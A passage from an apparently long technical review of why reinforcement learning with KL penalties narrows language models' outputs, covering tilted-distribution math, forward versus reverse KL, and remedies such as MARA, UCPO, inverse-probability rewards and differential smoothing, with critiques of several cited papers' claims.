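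When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1 whatever β is, so if one is 100 times as likely as the other in the reference model, it is also 100 times as likely in the target. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation with two equally correct groups of answers. One group was 15 times as likely as the other in the reference model, and it was still 15 times as likely after training.

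If both rewards and reference probabilities differ, β decides which answer wins. The two are equally likely when

R(b) − R(a) = β [log π₀(a) − log π₀(b)]

In another simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues used a common peak with a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one with a reward of 1. The formula predicted that the target would switch from the common peak to the rare one at a β of about 0.13. As predicted, the trained policy favoured the common peak at 0.15 and the rare one at 0.10.

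The range of β that leaves both a rare and a common answer with substantial probability can be small. Suppose the rare answer scores 0.1 more, but the common one was 100 times as likely before training. At β = 0.1 the common answer is still 37 times as likely, and at β = 0.01 the rare one is 220 times as likely. Each keeps at least a tenth of their joint probability only if β is between about 0.015 and 0.042. With three or more good answers, usually no β gives them all similar probabilities.

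### Full support and a single peak

Korbak et al. and GX-Chen et al. drew opposite lessons from the same formula, and the mathematical claims of both are correct. Korbak et al. compared the tilted distribution with one that maximises reward alone, which can put all its probability on a single text. Tilting multiplies each probability by a positive number, so every answer the reference model can give remains possible. GX-Chen et al. compared the tilted distribution with one that gives every high-reward answer a high probability, which they call "multimodal". In the table's third row, all 1,000 answers are still possible, but 999 of them share 4.3% of the probability.

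Claims that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse should specify whether they mean that the optimal distribution has full support or that it isn't concentrated on a few outputs. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, for example, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a model to write subtly flawed reasoning steps and added both a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, partly to avoid mode collapse. The optimum of their objective has full support, and the entropy bonus flattens the reference model's contribution. But the optimum still depends exponentially on reward, so it can be nearly single-peaked when the coefficients are small.

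The published version of the argument, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), says that common settings, including weak penalties and equal verifiable rewards, tend to put the target's mass on a single high-reward region. When β is small and a reward model gives every text a slightly different score, the objective itself creates this concentration, even from a perfectly even reference model. But when a checker gives all correct answers the same reward, the objective creates no concentration among them. If one correct answer has 99% of the correct group's probability in the target, it had 99% in the reference model too, and the entropy within the group, H(good) in the previous section, is unchanged. The fair criticism of equal rewards is that the objective doesn't correct a lopsided reference model.

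### Putting the reference model first

A common proposal for keeping variety is to swap the two models in the penalty, replacing the reverse KL, D(π‖π₀), with the forward KL, D(π₀‖π). The forward KL becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to anything the reference model produces, so it seems that it should force the policy to cover everything. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives the usual account, in which minimising the reverse KL is "mode-seeking" and minimising the forward KL is "mode-covering".

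The intuition comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one, such as a single bell curve to a target with two humps. No bell curve matches this target, so any fit is a compromise. The reverse KL heavily penalises placing probability in the gap between the humps, so the curve settles on one of them. The forward KL heavily penalises missing a hump, so the curve stretches across both.

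When GX-Chen and colleagues repeated this exercise with a distribution that had a separate probability for each outcome, minimising the KL divergence in either order recovered both humps. In either order, the divergence is zero only when the distributions are equal, so a model that can represent the target exactly has the same optimum either way. The intuition about bell curves also concerns divergence from a target, whereas the penalty in reinforcement learning measures divergence from the reference model and is balanced against reward.

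To find what a forward penalty aims at, differentiate Σ π(y) R(y) + β Σ π₀(y) log π(y), which contains the only parts of the objective that depend on the policy. With a multiplier Λ to keep the probabilities summing to one, the condition for each answer is R(y) + β π₀(y)/π(y) − Λ = 0, and so

π(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − R(y))

Λ is slightly above the highest reward. Answers with equal rewards have equal denominators, so a 100:1 ratio between them in the reference model stays 100:1 here too. As β shrinks, Λ approaches the highest reward and the best answer's denominator approaches zero, which gives that answer nearly all the probability.

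*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives a bound on this for choices between whole solution strategies. If the best strategy has probability q in the reference model and beats every other by at least Δ, all the others together keep at most β(1 − q)/Δ. With a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, that is less than 1%. The intuition is partly right, because a forward penalty leaves more probability on the other answers when β is very small. In the example with 1,000 answers at β = 0.001, the other 999 keep about 1% between them under the forward penalty and about 4 × 10⁻⁴¹ under the reverse one. But at β = 0.1, the forward penalty gives the best answer about 12 times as much probability as the reverse penalty does. The table shows that a forward penalty can have a nearly single-peaked optimum. It does not rank the two penalties, because the same β need not be equally strict under both.

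In an extreme case, one answer has a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0, the reference model gives that answer a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy gives the answer a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ under the reverse penalty and 90% under the forward penalty. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) favours the forward penalty on the grounds that the reverse penalty confines a policy to what its reference model already does. The example supports that claim about the optimum, though a training run would first have to find the answer. But the forward penalty does little to make the policy cover modes here, since 90% of the probability goes to one answer.

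GX-Chen and colleagues also proved that maximising reward with a forward KL penalty is not, in general, the same as minimising a forward KL from any fixed target. Minimising the forward KL from the tilted distribution would mean supervised fine-tuning on samples from it, which are hard to obtain. Methods that fine-tune a model on its own high-scoring outputs can be seen as approximations of this. The bell-curve intuition applies when a network is fitted to a target it cannot match exactly. Kruszewski and colleagues fit a model to the filtered distribution using a family of divergences that ranges from forward to reverse KL. Divergences at the forward end preserve more diversity but lose some precision.

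The order of the KL divergence also determines whether fitting the filtered distribution is a well-defined problem. Dymetman points out that the reverse KL from this distribution is infinite for any policy that gives some probability to a wrong answer, as real networks do. No value of β makes the filtered distribution the exact target of the standard objective, although the tilted distribution approaches it as β goes to zero. Dymetman attributes mode collapse to the reverse order when the network cannot represent its target. He therefore disagrees with GX-Chen and colleagues mainly about whether a language model is flexible enough to reach the optimum.

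Experiments comparing penalties have had mixed results. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that a reverse-KL objective produced a single style of solution, while a forward-KL objective produced several. Penalties based on the forward KL or the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence improved both pass@1 and pass@k (the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct). Pass@k fell with a reverse-KL penalty or no penalty. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the reverse penalty worked better than the forward one for mathematics on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because the forward penalty kept entropy higher than was useful.

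A forward KL penalty can help during training even if its optimum is narrow. The penalty is averaged over the reference model's outputs, so reducing it means making the trained model more likely to produce them. It can therefore act as continual rehearsal of what the model did before, and a finite run may benefit from that rehearsal without reaching the optimum.

### Changing the reward to spread the target

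GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy leaves the penalty alone and changes the reward. They call it mode anchored reward augmentation, or MARA. Developers choose a threshold τ above which an answer counts as good. Among the good answers in a batch, the method picks as its anchor, z, the one that the reference model finds most likely. Every good answer y then receives the reward

R(z) + β [log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)]

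Answers below the threshold keep their ordinary reward. The bonus exactly offsets differences in the probabilities that the reference model assigns to good answers, so each good answer has the same weight in the tilted distribution, π₀(z) exp(R(z)/β), before rescaling.

In the prime-number example with β = 0.1, the anchor is 7, which keeps its reward of 1. The answers 2, 3 and 5 are each a quarter as likely as 7, so each gets a bonus of 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. The target is then almost exactly the even model from the first section, which spreads probability more evenly than the filtered distribution but is further from the base model.

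MARA doesn't measure how different two answers are, which makes it simple to add to existing code but also limits it. Its target gives equal probability to every string above the threshold, so an idea with a thousand such phrasings gets a thousand times the probability of an idea with one. The method also removes the reference model's influence above the threshold, so if a reward model mistakenly gives an odd text a high score, the target gives that text the same probability as the best ordinary answer.

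In the first test, Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, had to generate a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and either answer earned a reward if the format was correct. With the ordinary reward, all but one run across a range of β values and random seeds collapsed onto a single answer, and most settled on 1, which the starting model preferred. With MARA, many runs produced 1 and 2 almost equally often, at about the same accuracy, and this worked with both orders of the KL penalty.

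The objective does not fully explain the collapsed runs. The two answers earned equal rewards, so the target kept the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless that model almost never answered 2, the runs narrowed more than the target required, and any run that settled on 2 was contrary to it. MARA may have helped partly by counteracting whatever else in training caused the collapse.

In a second experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests from real chat logs, using a learned reward model. They then sampled ten answers to each test prompt and scored them with a different reward model. The comparison methods were GRPO and RLOO, reinforcement learning algorithms that evaluate each answer relative to others for the same prompt.

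| Model | Reward on test prompts | Semantic diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA had the highest rewards and the largest number of distinct kinds of answer, but the standard errors on the last column are about 0.25, so only the forward version is clearly ahead. Semantic diversity, which measures how far apart the answers lie in an embedding space, fell below its starting value under every method, and MARA did no better than the others.

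The third test, on drug discovery, used a language model that writes molecules as strings of characters. The reward combined predicted binding to a target protein with how easily chemists could make the molecule. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, an established algorithm, and allowed 10,000 reward evaluations per run. The number of unique molecules with a reward above 0.80 rose from 6,569 to 6,834 in one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 in another. Structural variety was about the same or slightly lower. MARA's advantage also depended on a setting called sigma. At a stricter reward threshold in the second task, MARA found 1,235 molecules to REINVENT's 1,098 at one sigma value, but 1,404 to REINVENT's 1,488 at another. The gains are small and mostly in how quickly the model finds good molecules.

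*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a related fix, which divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it. This gives rare successes more weight and moves the policy towards giving each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. If the reward only marks outcomes as right or wrong, this target also spreads probability evenly over the correct ones. With either method, one can keep reinforcement learning and a KL penalty while aiming at a varied distribution.

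### The most reward that a given distance can buy

The tilted distribution also gives the highest average reward possible at its KL divergence from the reference model. A policy with more reward at the same divergence would score higher on the penalised objective, which the tilted distribution already maximises. Lowering β therefore traces a frontier that shows the greatest achievable gain in reward at each KL divergence.

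Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a paper from Apple, derived an exact expression for that gain. The starting point is the formula for the reward in terms of π\*, R(y) = β log [π\*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. Its average under the tilted distribution is β D(π\*‖π₀) + β log Z. Its average under the reference model is −β D(π₀‖π\*) + β log Z. Subtracting the second from the first gives

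gain = β [D(π\*‖π₀) + D(π₀‖π\*)]

For the prime-number example at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.032 and 0.043 nats. They sum to 0.075, which equals the rise in success rate from 87.5% to 95.0%.

The result also explains why reward in RLHF experiments tends to rise with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, which Korbak and colleagues had left unexplained. If rewards follow a normal distribution with variance σ² under the starting model, tilting raises their mean by σ²/β and produces a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats. Eliminating β gives a gain of √(2σ² × KL). For other reward distributions the square root is only approximate, but the formula with two divergences remains exact.

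Monteiro Paes and colleagues rewrote the gain as a covariance under the reference model, which lets one estimate the frontier without training. One draws many answers from the reference model, scores them, and weights each by exp(R/β). The weighted average reward minus the plain average estimates the gain, and the same quantities can be used to estimate the KL divergence. About 1,000 answers per prompt were usually enough, but small values of β needed more because a few high-scoring answers then carry nearly all the weight.

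The comparison with this limit covered four methods. Best-of-N sampling involves no training, and simply draws N answers from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. An answer can win only if it is drawn at least once, so no answer becomes more than N times as likely, and the KL divergence is at most log N. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms with a KL penalty. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The reference models were Zephyr-7B for the safety task and Pythia-1B for the summarising task, both after supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the largest gain in reward that each method reached within the range of distances studied.

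| Method | Safety | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.76 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.72 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.12 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.08 | 0.214 |
| DPO | 1.69 | 0.218 |

Best-of-N stayed on or near the frontier at every distance, and the three training methods fell well below it even after an extensive search over their settings. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DPO, which doesn't train on the reward that the test measures. The PPO result for summaries is also uncertain, because the two best runs were so noisy that Monteiro Paes and colleagues left them out of their main comparison.

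The method used to estimate the limit also favours best-of-N at large distances. An estimate from n samples cannot give a KL divergence above log n, which is 9.21 nats for the 10,000 samples used here, and the safety curve ends at 9.14. The estimated gain also cannot exceed the gain from picking the best of those samples. Best-of-10,000 therefore matches the estimated limit almost by construction at that end of the curve. The close match at smaller distances is better evidence that best-of-N comes near the true limit. At the high end, best-of-N also requires nearly 10,000 answers and as many reward scores for each query.

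The frontier shows how much reward a method gains for a given KL divergence from the base model, but neither quantity measures variety. For example, two models that always name a prime below ten can earn the same reward and both lie half a bit from the base model, yet differ in entropy. The even model, which names 2, 3, 5 and 7 with equal probability, has an entropy of 2 bits. A model that answers 7 about 87% of the time and splits the rest equally between 2, 3 and 5 has an entropy of 0.76 bits.

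A method can even be close to the frontier while producing almost no variety. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally likely answers, one of them slightly better than the rest, best-of-10,000 returns the same answer 99.995% of the time. Falling short of the frontier also doesn't show that a method has narrowed the model. A policy's shortfall on the penalised objective is β times its divergence from the tilted distribution, because J(π) = β log Z − β D(π‖π\*). A policy can diverge by dropping good answers, but also by spreading probability more evenly than the target does or by continuing to make mistakes.

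## Why training can narrow a model more than its objective requires

When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model to output either 1 or 2, nearly every run with the ordinary reward settled on a single number, even though the optimal policy would have kept the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s. The narrowing must therefore come from how training searches for the optimum, not from the objective. Training sees only a few sampled answers at a time, and an ordinary gradient step tends to change the probabilities of common answers more than those of rare ones. Either effect can narrow a model, and several research groups have tried to work out by how much and how to counter it.

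### How a lead among correct answers grows

With a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, the even and collapsed models in the prime-number example score the same. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* states the general theorem that any policy putting all its probability on correct answers is optimal, however it divides that probability among them. Every such policy has an average reward of 1, which is the highest possible when each answer scores 0 or 1.

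If an objective rates many policies as equally good, something else must push training towards the narrow ones. The paper describes such a push in GRPO, which samples a group of k answers to each prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. If a fraction f of the group is wrong, every correct answer has the same advantage, √[f/(1 − f)].

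1. Sampling is uneven. An answer with probability p turns up kp times on average, so common answers fill most of the group. Luck adds to the imbalance, since eight samples can't divide equally among three equally likely answers.
2. Frequent answers get larger updates. Each copy of a correct answer contributes the same push, so an answer that turns up five times gets five times the push of one that turns up once.
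3. The ratio between answers diverges. For two correct answers with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected change in log(p₁/p₂) at each update is ηAk(p₁ − p₂), where η is the learning rate and A is the advantage. The more common answer pulls ahead, and its larger lead makes the next change larger.
4. Answers much rarer than 1/k drop out of the samples. With groups of eight, an answer with a probability of 1% appears in about 8% of groups. In the other groups it gets no push of its own, and it tends to lose probability as the sampled correct answers gain.

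The paper calls the last step irreversible, which is too strong. An answer with a 1% probability still appears in about one in every 13 groups. It can gain probability if the group also contains wrong answers, although it may still lose probability if a common correct answer appears many times and is reinforced much more. Recovery becomes less likely as the answer gets rarer.

To check the four steps, the researchers built a toy model that chooses among 20 tokens, three of them correct, and trained it for 300 updates. They tried three starting ratios among the correct tokens, with five random seeds each. When the ratio started at 4:2:1, the most likely token came to dominate in every run, and the entropy among correct tokens ended at about 16% of its maximum, roughly that of a 96:4 split between two answers. When it started at 1.5:1.2:1, the same token dominated every time, but the final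 entropy was 32% of the maximum, equivalent to a split of about 89:11. From an even start, one token still came to dominate in every run, but it was the same token in only three of the five, and each of the other two dominated once. The total probability of correct tokens stayed high throughout, so accuracy did not reveal the narrowing.

It is less clear that this loop operates the same way in a language model. In the paper's main experiments, training goes through 10,000 problems twice and samples eight answers to each problem per pass, so the model produces only 16 answers to any one problem. The loop ran for 300 updates in the toy model, so it has no time to run on a single problem here. In the paper's analysis, however, an "answer" is a cluster of solutions with the same underlying strategy, and a strategy can recur across thousands of problems. The loop may therefore work on strategies,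 but this can't be tested in the toy model, which has only one prompt.

### Whether the lead must end in collapse

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* goes further and calls collapse inevitable for any model trained to maximise average reward. It reduces training to a choice among outcomes. Each outcome i has a score zᵢ, called a logit, and its probability pᵢ is proportional to exp(zᵢ), a rule known as softmax. Training follows the exact gradient of the average reward in continuous time, so there is no sampling noise. The central theorem is

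d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where aᵢ is the reward of outcome i minus the current average reward. The proof needs two facts. The gradient of the average reward with respect to zᵢ is pᵢaᵢ, and log(pᵢ/pⱼ) equals zᵢ − zⱼ.

An outcome's update is therefore multiplied by its probability. The paper infers that the outcome with the largest update gains on the others, and that its growing probability makes its next update larger. By this reasoning, the ratio of its probability to that of every other outcome grows exponentially until it has all the probability. The argument is supposed to hold even when rewards are equal, and regardless of exploration, regularisation or optimiser.

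The theorem is correct, but the conclusion does not follow, because the advantages shrink as the model improves. Suppose that two correct answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂ and that the model fails with probability q. The average reward is 1 − q, so both correct answers have an advantage of q, and the theorem gives

d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = q(p₁ − p₂)

The ratio changes more slowly as failures become rare, and if the model never fails, it stays at its current value. GRPO behaves similarly, because a group with no wrong answers has no differences in reward and produces no update. For a model that is right 99% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no wrong answers.

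The drift does not fade quickly enough to stop altogether. If there is only one wrong answer, the equations have an exact solution. Writing u for the lead (p₁ − p₂)/(p₁ + p₂),

u³/(1 − u²)² = constant × (1 − q)/q

The right-hand side grows without limit as q approaches zero, so u approaches 1. The table shows a model that starts with a probability of 30% on one correct answer, 20% on another, and 50% on a wrong one.

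| Failure rate | Split between the two correct answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60:40 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 73:27 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 83:17 | 4.8 |
| 0.1% | 93:7 | 12.8 |

Collapse is inevitable here only with unlimited training. Reaching a failure rate of 0.1% takes about 35 times as long as reaching 5%, and a run that stopped at 5% would still give the rarer answer more than a quarter of the time. The growth isn't exponential either. Even with just one right and one wrong outcome, the log of their ratio changes at the rate 2p₁p₂, so the ratio eventually grows linearly.

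The result also depends on the optimiser. Natural-gradient methods measure a step by how much it changes the distribution rather than the logits, which cancels the factor of pᵢ. The log-ratio between two answers then changes at a rate equal to the difference between their rewards. That difference is zero for two correct answers, so a 60:40 split between them stays 60:40 all the way to perfect accuracy. The paper's abstract describes this rule, with a log-ratio that "evolves linearly in their reward difference", which contradicts its own theorem. Language models share parameters across all their answers and usually train with optimisers that match neither rule exactly, so neither calculation gives their actual drift.

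With a KL penalty, the only optimum for any positive β is the tilted distribution, which has full support and keeps equally rewarded answers in their original ratio. However, the pull towards that ratio is weak when β is small. Under softmax gradients, the pull on an answer is also proportional to the answer's probability, so an answer that has become rare returns slowly. This may partly explain why GX-Chen and colleagues' penalised runs collapsed. Many runs with verifiable rewards have no such pull, including those in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, which set β to zero.

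None of these calculations includes sampling noise, which can narrow a model even when the average drift is zero. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) first shows that an ideal update multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. It then describes a model that trains repeatedly on its own samples, each with a reward of 1. Nothing favours one answer over another, and the average change in the model's parameters is zero.

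Entropy nevertheless falls on average. If a model gives two answers equal probability, whichever one it samples gains probability, so the update makes the probabilities less even either way. When the probabilities start out unequal, a single update can raise or lower entropy, but Huang and colleagues prove that the expected change is never positive as long as entropy is a concave function of the parameters over the range of the step. For two answers with softmax logits and small steps, this condition holds until one answer's probability passes about 82%.

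This explains how the toy model could collapse from an even start, where the expected drift between correct tokens is zero. Noise gives one token a small lead, and the drift then enlarges it. Huang and colleagues also reversed the reward, giving every sample −1, so that training mostly pushed down common answers. Their theorem still predicts that expected entropy will fall, but through rare, sharp drops, which they report seeing. In GRPO the noise must come from groups that contain both right and wrong answers, since a group whose rewards are all equal has no effect.

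*Beyond Mode Collapse* offers a rival explanation based on the direction of the KL divergence. It describes GRPO as minimising the reverse KL from a distribution proportional to exp(reward/α), in the limit as α goes to zero, and takes that limit to put all the probability on the single best answer. But with a right-or-wrong reward, all correct answers score equally, so the limit is an even distribution over them. The explanation fits better when one solution is strictly best, as in many of the combinatorial problems on which the paper tests its remedy. The remedy adds a term that matches the model's relative preferences within each group of sampled answers to their rewards. On text problems, it raised solution quality, measured against near-optimal solutions, from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9%, which is a useful gain but doesn't show whether the answers became more varied.

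### Updates that favour rarer answers

If common answers pull ahead because they receive larger updates, an obvious remedy is to give more weight to rare ones. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, or UCPO, does so with the objective

log C − τ D(u‖s)

where C is the success rate, s is the model's distribution over correct answers only, and u is the even distribution over the same answers. The first term is highest when the model is always right and the second when it is equally likely to give any correct answer. For any positive τ the only optimum is therefore the even, always-correct policy.

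UCPO leaves the total push on the correct answers in a group unchanged, but divides a fraction τ of it (0.2 in the experiments) in inverse proportion to their probabilities and the rest equally. If a group contains two correct answers and one is four times as likely as the other, the common one receives 44% of the push and the rare one 56%, instead of half each. The effect may be much cruder for written solutions, because the probability of a solution is a product over hundreds or thousands of tokens, and two solutions can easily differ by many orders of magnitude. Taken literally, the formula would then give nearly all of the fraction τ to the least likely correct solution in the group.

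The researchers trained three models on competition-style mathematics problems and tested them on five benchmarks. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@64 scores.

| Starting model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

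UCPO gained between 3.5 and 4.8 points at pass@64, but lost two points at pass@1 on the smallest model and almost none on the others. Its largest gain over GRPO on the AIME 2024 contest was 13.3 points, with Qwen2.5-7B, which is only four more problems solved out of 30. A competing method that adds an entropy bonus to the advantage came within 0.2 points of UCPO's average pass@64 on the second model.

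The diversity measure, which is more direct, is the fraction of mathematical expressions in a correct solution that are absent from the other correct solutions to the same problem. It averaged 0.182 for GRPO and 0.215 for UCPO, with the largest relative gain, 45%, on AIME problems. Adding an ordinary entropy bonus to the objective lowered the average to 0.154. In the toy model, such a bonus raised total entropy partly by putting probability on wrong tokens. The paper also points out that when every answer in a group is correct, the reward has no effect on the update, so the bonus alone pushes the model to spread probability over wrong answers as well as right ones.

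The inverse-probability method from *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, which cancels the factor of pᵢ in the theorem. For two equally rewarded outcomes, the log-ratio then changes at the rate −(p₁ − p₂)R, where R is the sum of the rewards of all outcomes. Because the sign is now negative, any difference between the two probabilities shrinks.

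The version for GRPO estimates each outcome's probability from its share of the group. Suppose a group of eight contains one correct outcome seven times and another correct outcome once. Their rewards become 8/7 and 8, and the group's average is 2. The common outcome has a negative advantage despite being correct, and the rare one has a large positive advantage. Ordinary GRPO would make no update, because all eight rewards would be equal. Because rewards can become very large for rare outcomes, the method sets a lower limit on the estimated probability.

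The researchers first tested the correction on a grid, where a policy starts in one corner, moves one step at a time along any axis, and collects a reward where it stops. The rewards have 2ⁿ equal peaks in n dimensions. In two dimensions, GRPO ended up on only one of the four peaks, even with an entropy bonus, while the corrected version found all four. The corrected version's distance from the target distribution was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for GRPO. In four dimensions, with 16 peaks, the correction reduced the distance much less, from 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.7 × 10⁻⁴.

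A second grid had two equally rewarded end points, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by seven. The policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training but soon reached only the one with 35 paths. With the correction, the policy continued to reach both about equally often, although it settled on a few paths to each. The correction preserves variety only among whatever the developer counts as outcomes.

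The strongest results come from HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles whose valid answers can all be listed. In each puzzle, the model must propose causal graphs, block structures or logical formulas that fit some observations. The researchers trained Gemma-3 4B, a small language model, then sampled from it repeatedly and counted how many of the valid answers it produced.

| Training method | Causal graphs | Block structures | Logical formulas |
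|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| GRPO with inverse-probability rewards | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

Both methods used KL regularisation and the same sampling budget, so the difference is good evidence that the updates caused much of the narrowing. However, the size of the gain depended on the settings. With the same lower limit on probabilities, the model recovered 44% of causal graphs when trained with groups of 16, 26% with groups of 32 and 42% with groups of 64.

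The method would also be hard to use on essays or long proofs. If every text in a group is different, each has the same share of the group, so the method divides every reward by the same number, which has no effect once GRPO has rescaled the advantages. Developers would need a way to recognise when two different texts contain the same answer.

### Rewarding variety only among correct answers

In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trace the loss of variety to two biases. They analyse a simplified form of training in which a developer samples N answers from the base model, marks the correct ones, and finds the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective.

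Selection bias arises because training can reward only the correct answers it samples. An answer with base probability p appears at least once in N samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With eight samples, this is 98% for an answer with a base probability of 40% and 8% for one with a base probability of 1%. A correct answer that does not appear gets a reward of zero, like a mistake, and loses probability to the correct answers that do appear. This narrows the model for much the same reason as the fourth step in UCPO's account.

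Of the two biases, only selection bias changes the mix of correct answers. Gai and colleagues say that reinforcement bias also sharpens the distribution, because common answers gain more probability than rare ones. But if the sample includes every correct answer, each gains in proportion to its base probability. This multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same, as they do in the tilted distribution with equal rewards. For example, if two correct answers rise from 40% and 10% to 60% and 15%, the first gains four times as much but is still four times as likely as the second.

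Their remedy, differential smoothing, subtracts γ log π₀(y) from the reward of each correct answer, where π₀ is the base model. Since the logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, rare correct answers get a larger bonus. At the optimum, each correct answer's probability is proportional to π₀(y)^(1 − γ/β). If γ is half of β, a 100:1 ratio between two correct answers in the base model becomes 10:1. If γ equals β, all correct answers are equally likely, as under MARA. An ordinary entropy bonus would flatten the probabilities of wrong answers too, whereas the full method does the reverse by reducing the reward of unlikely wrong answers.

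Gai and colleagues present a theorem to show that differential smoothing, the bonus for correct answers, beats a bonus for all answers on both accuracy and variety. They measure variety with σ, which is the sum of the squared shares of the correct answers, minus one. A lower σ means more variety. But the theorem states that σ is at least as high under differential smoothing as under the general bonus, so the inequality as printed contradicts their claim about variety.

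Reversing the sign wouldn't produce the promised gain either. The proof uses the same value of γ/β for both methods, and this value alone determines the shares of the correct answers, so both methods have the same σ. The proof does show that differential smoothing can match the general bonus on variety and accuracy while staying at least as close to the base model, which is a reasonable argument for leaving wrong answers out of the bonus. But it doesn't prove that variety increases, and when the general bonus is zero, the method chosen in the proof is ordinary training.

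The case for differential smoothing rests on experiments. In practice, the method adds the bonus to GRPO's advantages and uses the current model's probabilities in place of the base model's. On Countdown, a game of combining three or four given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, its pass@k was about 4% higher than GRPO's at every k. On mathematics benchmarks, the gains were 0.2 to 2.9 points at pass@1 and 0.5 to 6.7 points at pass@64. In another comparison, with 8,192 attempts per problem, GRPO scored 3.8 points below the model it started from, while differential smoothing scored 1.6 points above it. The combined method also did better than either half alone, which suggests that treating right and wrong answers differently helped.

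### Whether models pay for performance with entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, proposed a simple relation between a model's entropy H and its performance R on test problems:

R = −a exp(H) + b

Here H is the average entropy of the next token, and a and b are positive constants fitted to the data. Performance rises as entropy falls, reaching its limit of b − a at zero entropy. Cui and colleagues concluded that a model improves by using up entropy and stops improving when none is left. They fitted the curve to reinforcement learning runs without any method for maintaining entropy.

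The formula is false as a statement about all possible models. In the prime-number example, the even and collapsed models are both always right, but the even model has 2 bits of entropy and the collapsed model has none. The formula could still describe a typical training run. Entropy usually falls during training while performance rises, and a curve with two free constants can fit two quantities that change together even if neither causes the other.

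Huang and colleagues describe a case in which a model is trained on its own samples and every answer gets the same reward. The model has nothing to learn, but sampling noise still reduces its entropy without improving its performance. Some of the entropy lost in ordinary training may also do nothing to improve performance.

Another test is to raise entropy deliberately with an entropy bonus, which should always hurt performance if improving performance requires losing entropy. Gai and colleagues added an entropy bonus to GRPO on four tasks and measured pass@8. They also asked GPT-5 to estimate how many distinct solutions each problem had.

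| Task | Estimated solutions per problem | Pass@8, GRPO | Pass@8 with entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | 47.1 | 38.1 |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | 78.6 | 72.6 |
| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| Countdown | 15.7 | 73.4 | 76.8 |

The bonus hurt performance on the tasks with few solutions and improved it on those with many. Four tasks with different models and settings can't establish a general rule, and variety helps pass@8 more than it helps the single-attempt accuracy most benchmarks use. But the relation between entropy and performance depends on the task.

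The effect of preserving entropy may also depend on the model. Cui and colleagues' KL-Cov method slows the loss of entropy by restraining the tokens that contribute most to it. In the experiments for *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, KL-Cov raised average pass@1 from 47.4 to 48.8 on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B but lowered it from 34.1 to 31.6 on Qwen2.5-7B.

The curve is therefore better read as a summary of ordinary training than as a law. It could help predict where a run will level off if its settings stay the same, but it doesn't limit what other settings can achieve. For example, Jiang and colleagues' guided training beat ordinary reinforcement learning on MATH at slightly higher entropy.

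## Narrowing that comes from example answers and human preferences

Sampling noise and uneven gradient steps can narrow a model even when the reward treats all good answers alike. The data that people supply can also narrow it. A dataset for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually contains one answer to each prompt, and a preference dataset records which of two answers a rater liked better. A model could fit either kind of data perfectly and still give much less varied answers than the people who supplied the data would.

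### One example answer per prompt

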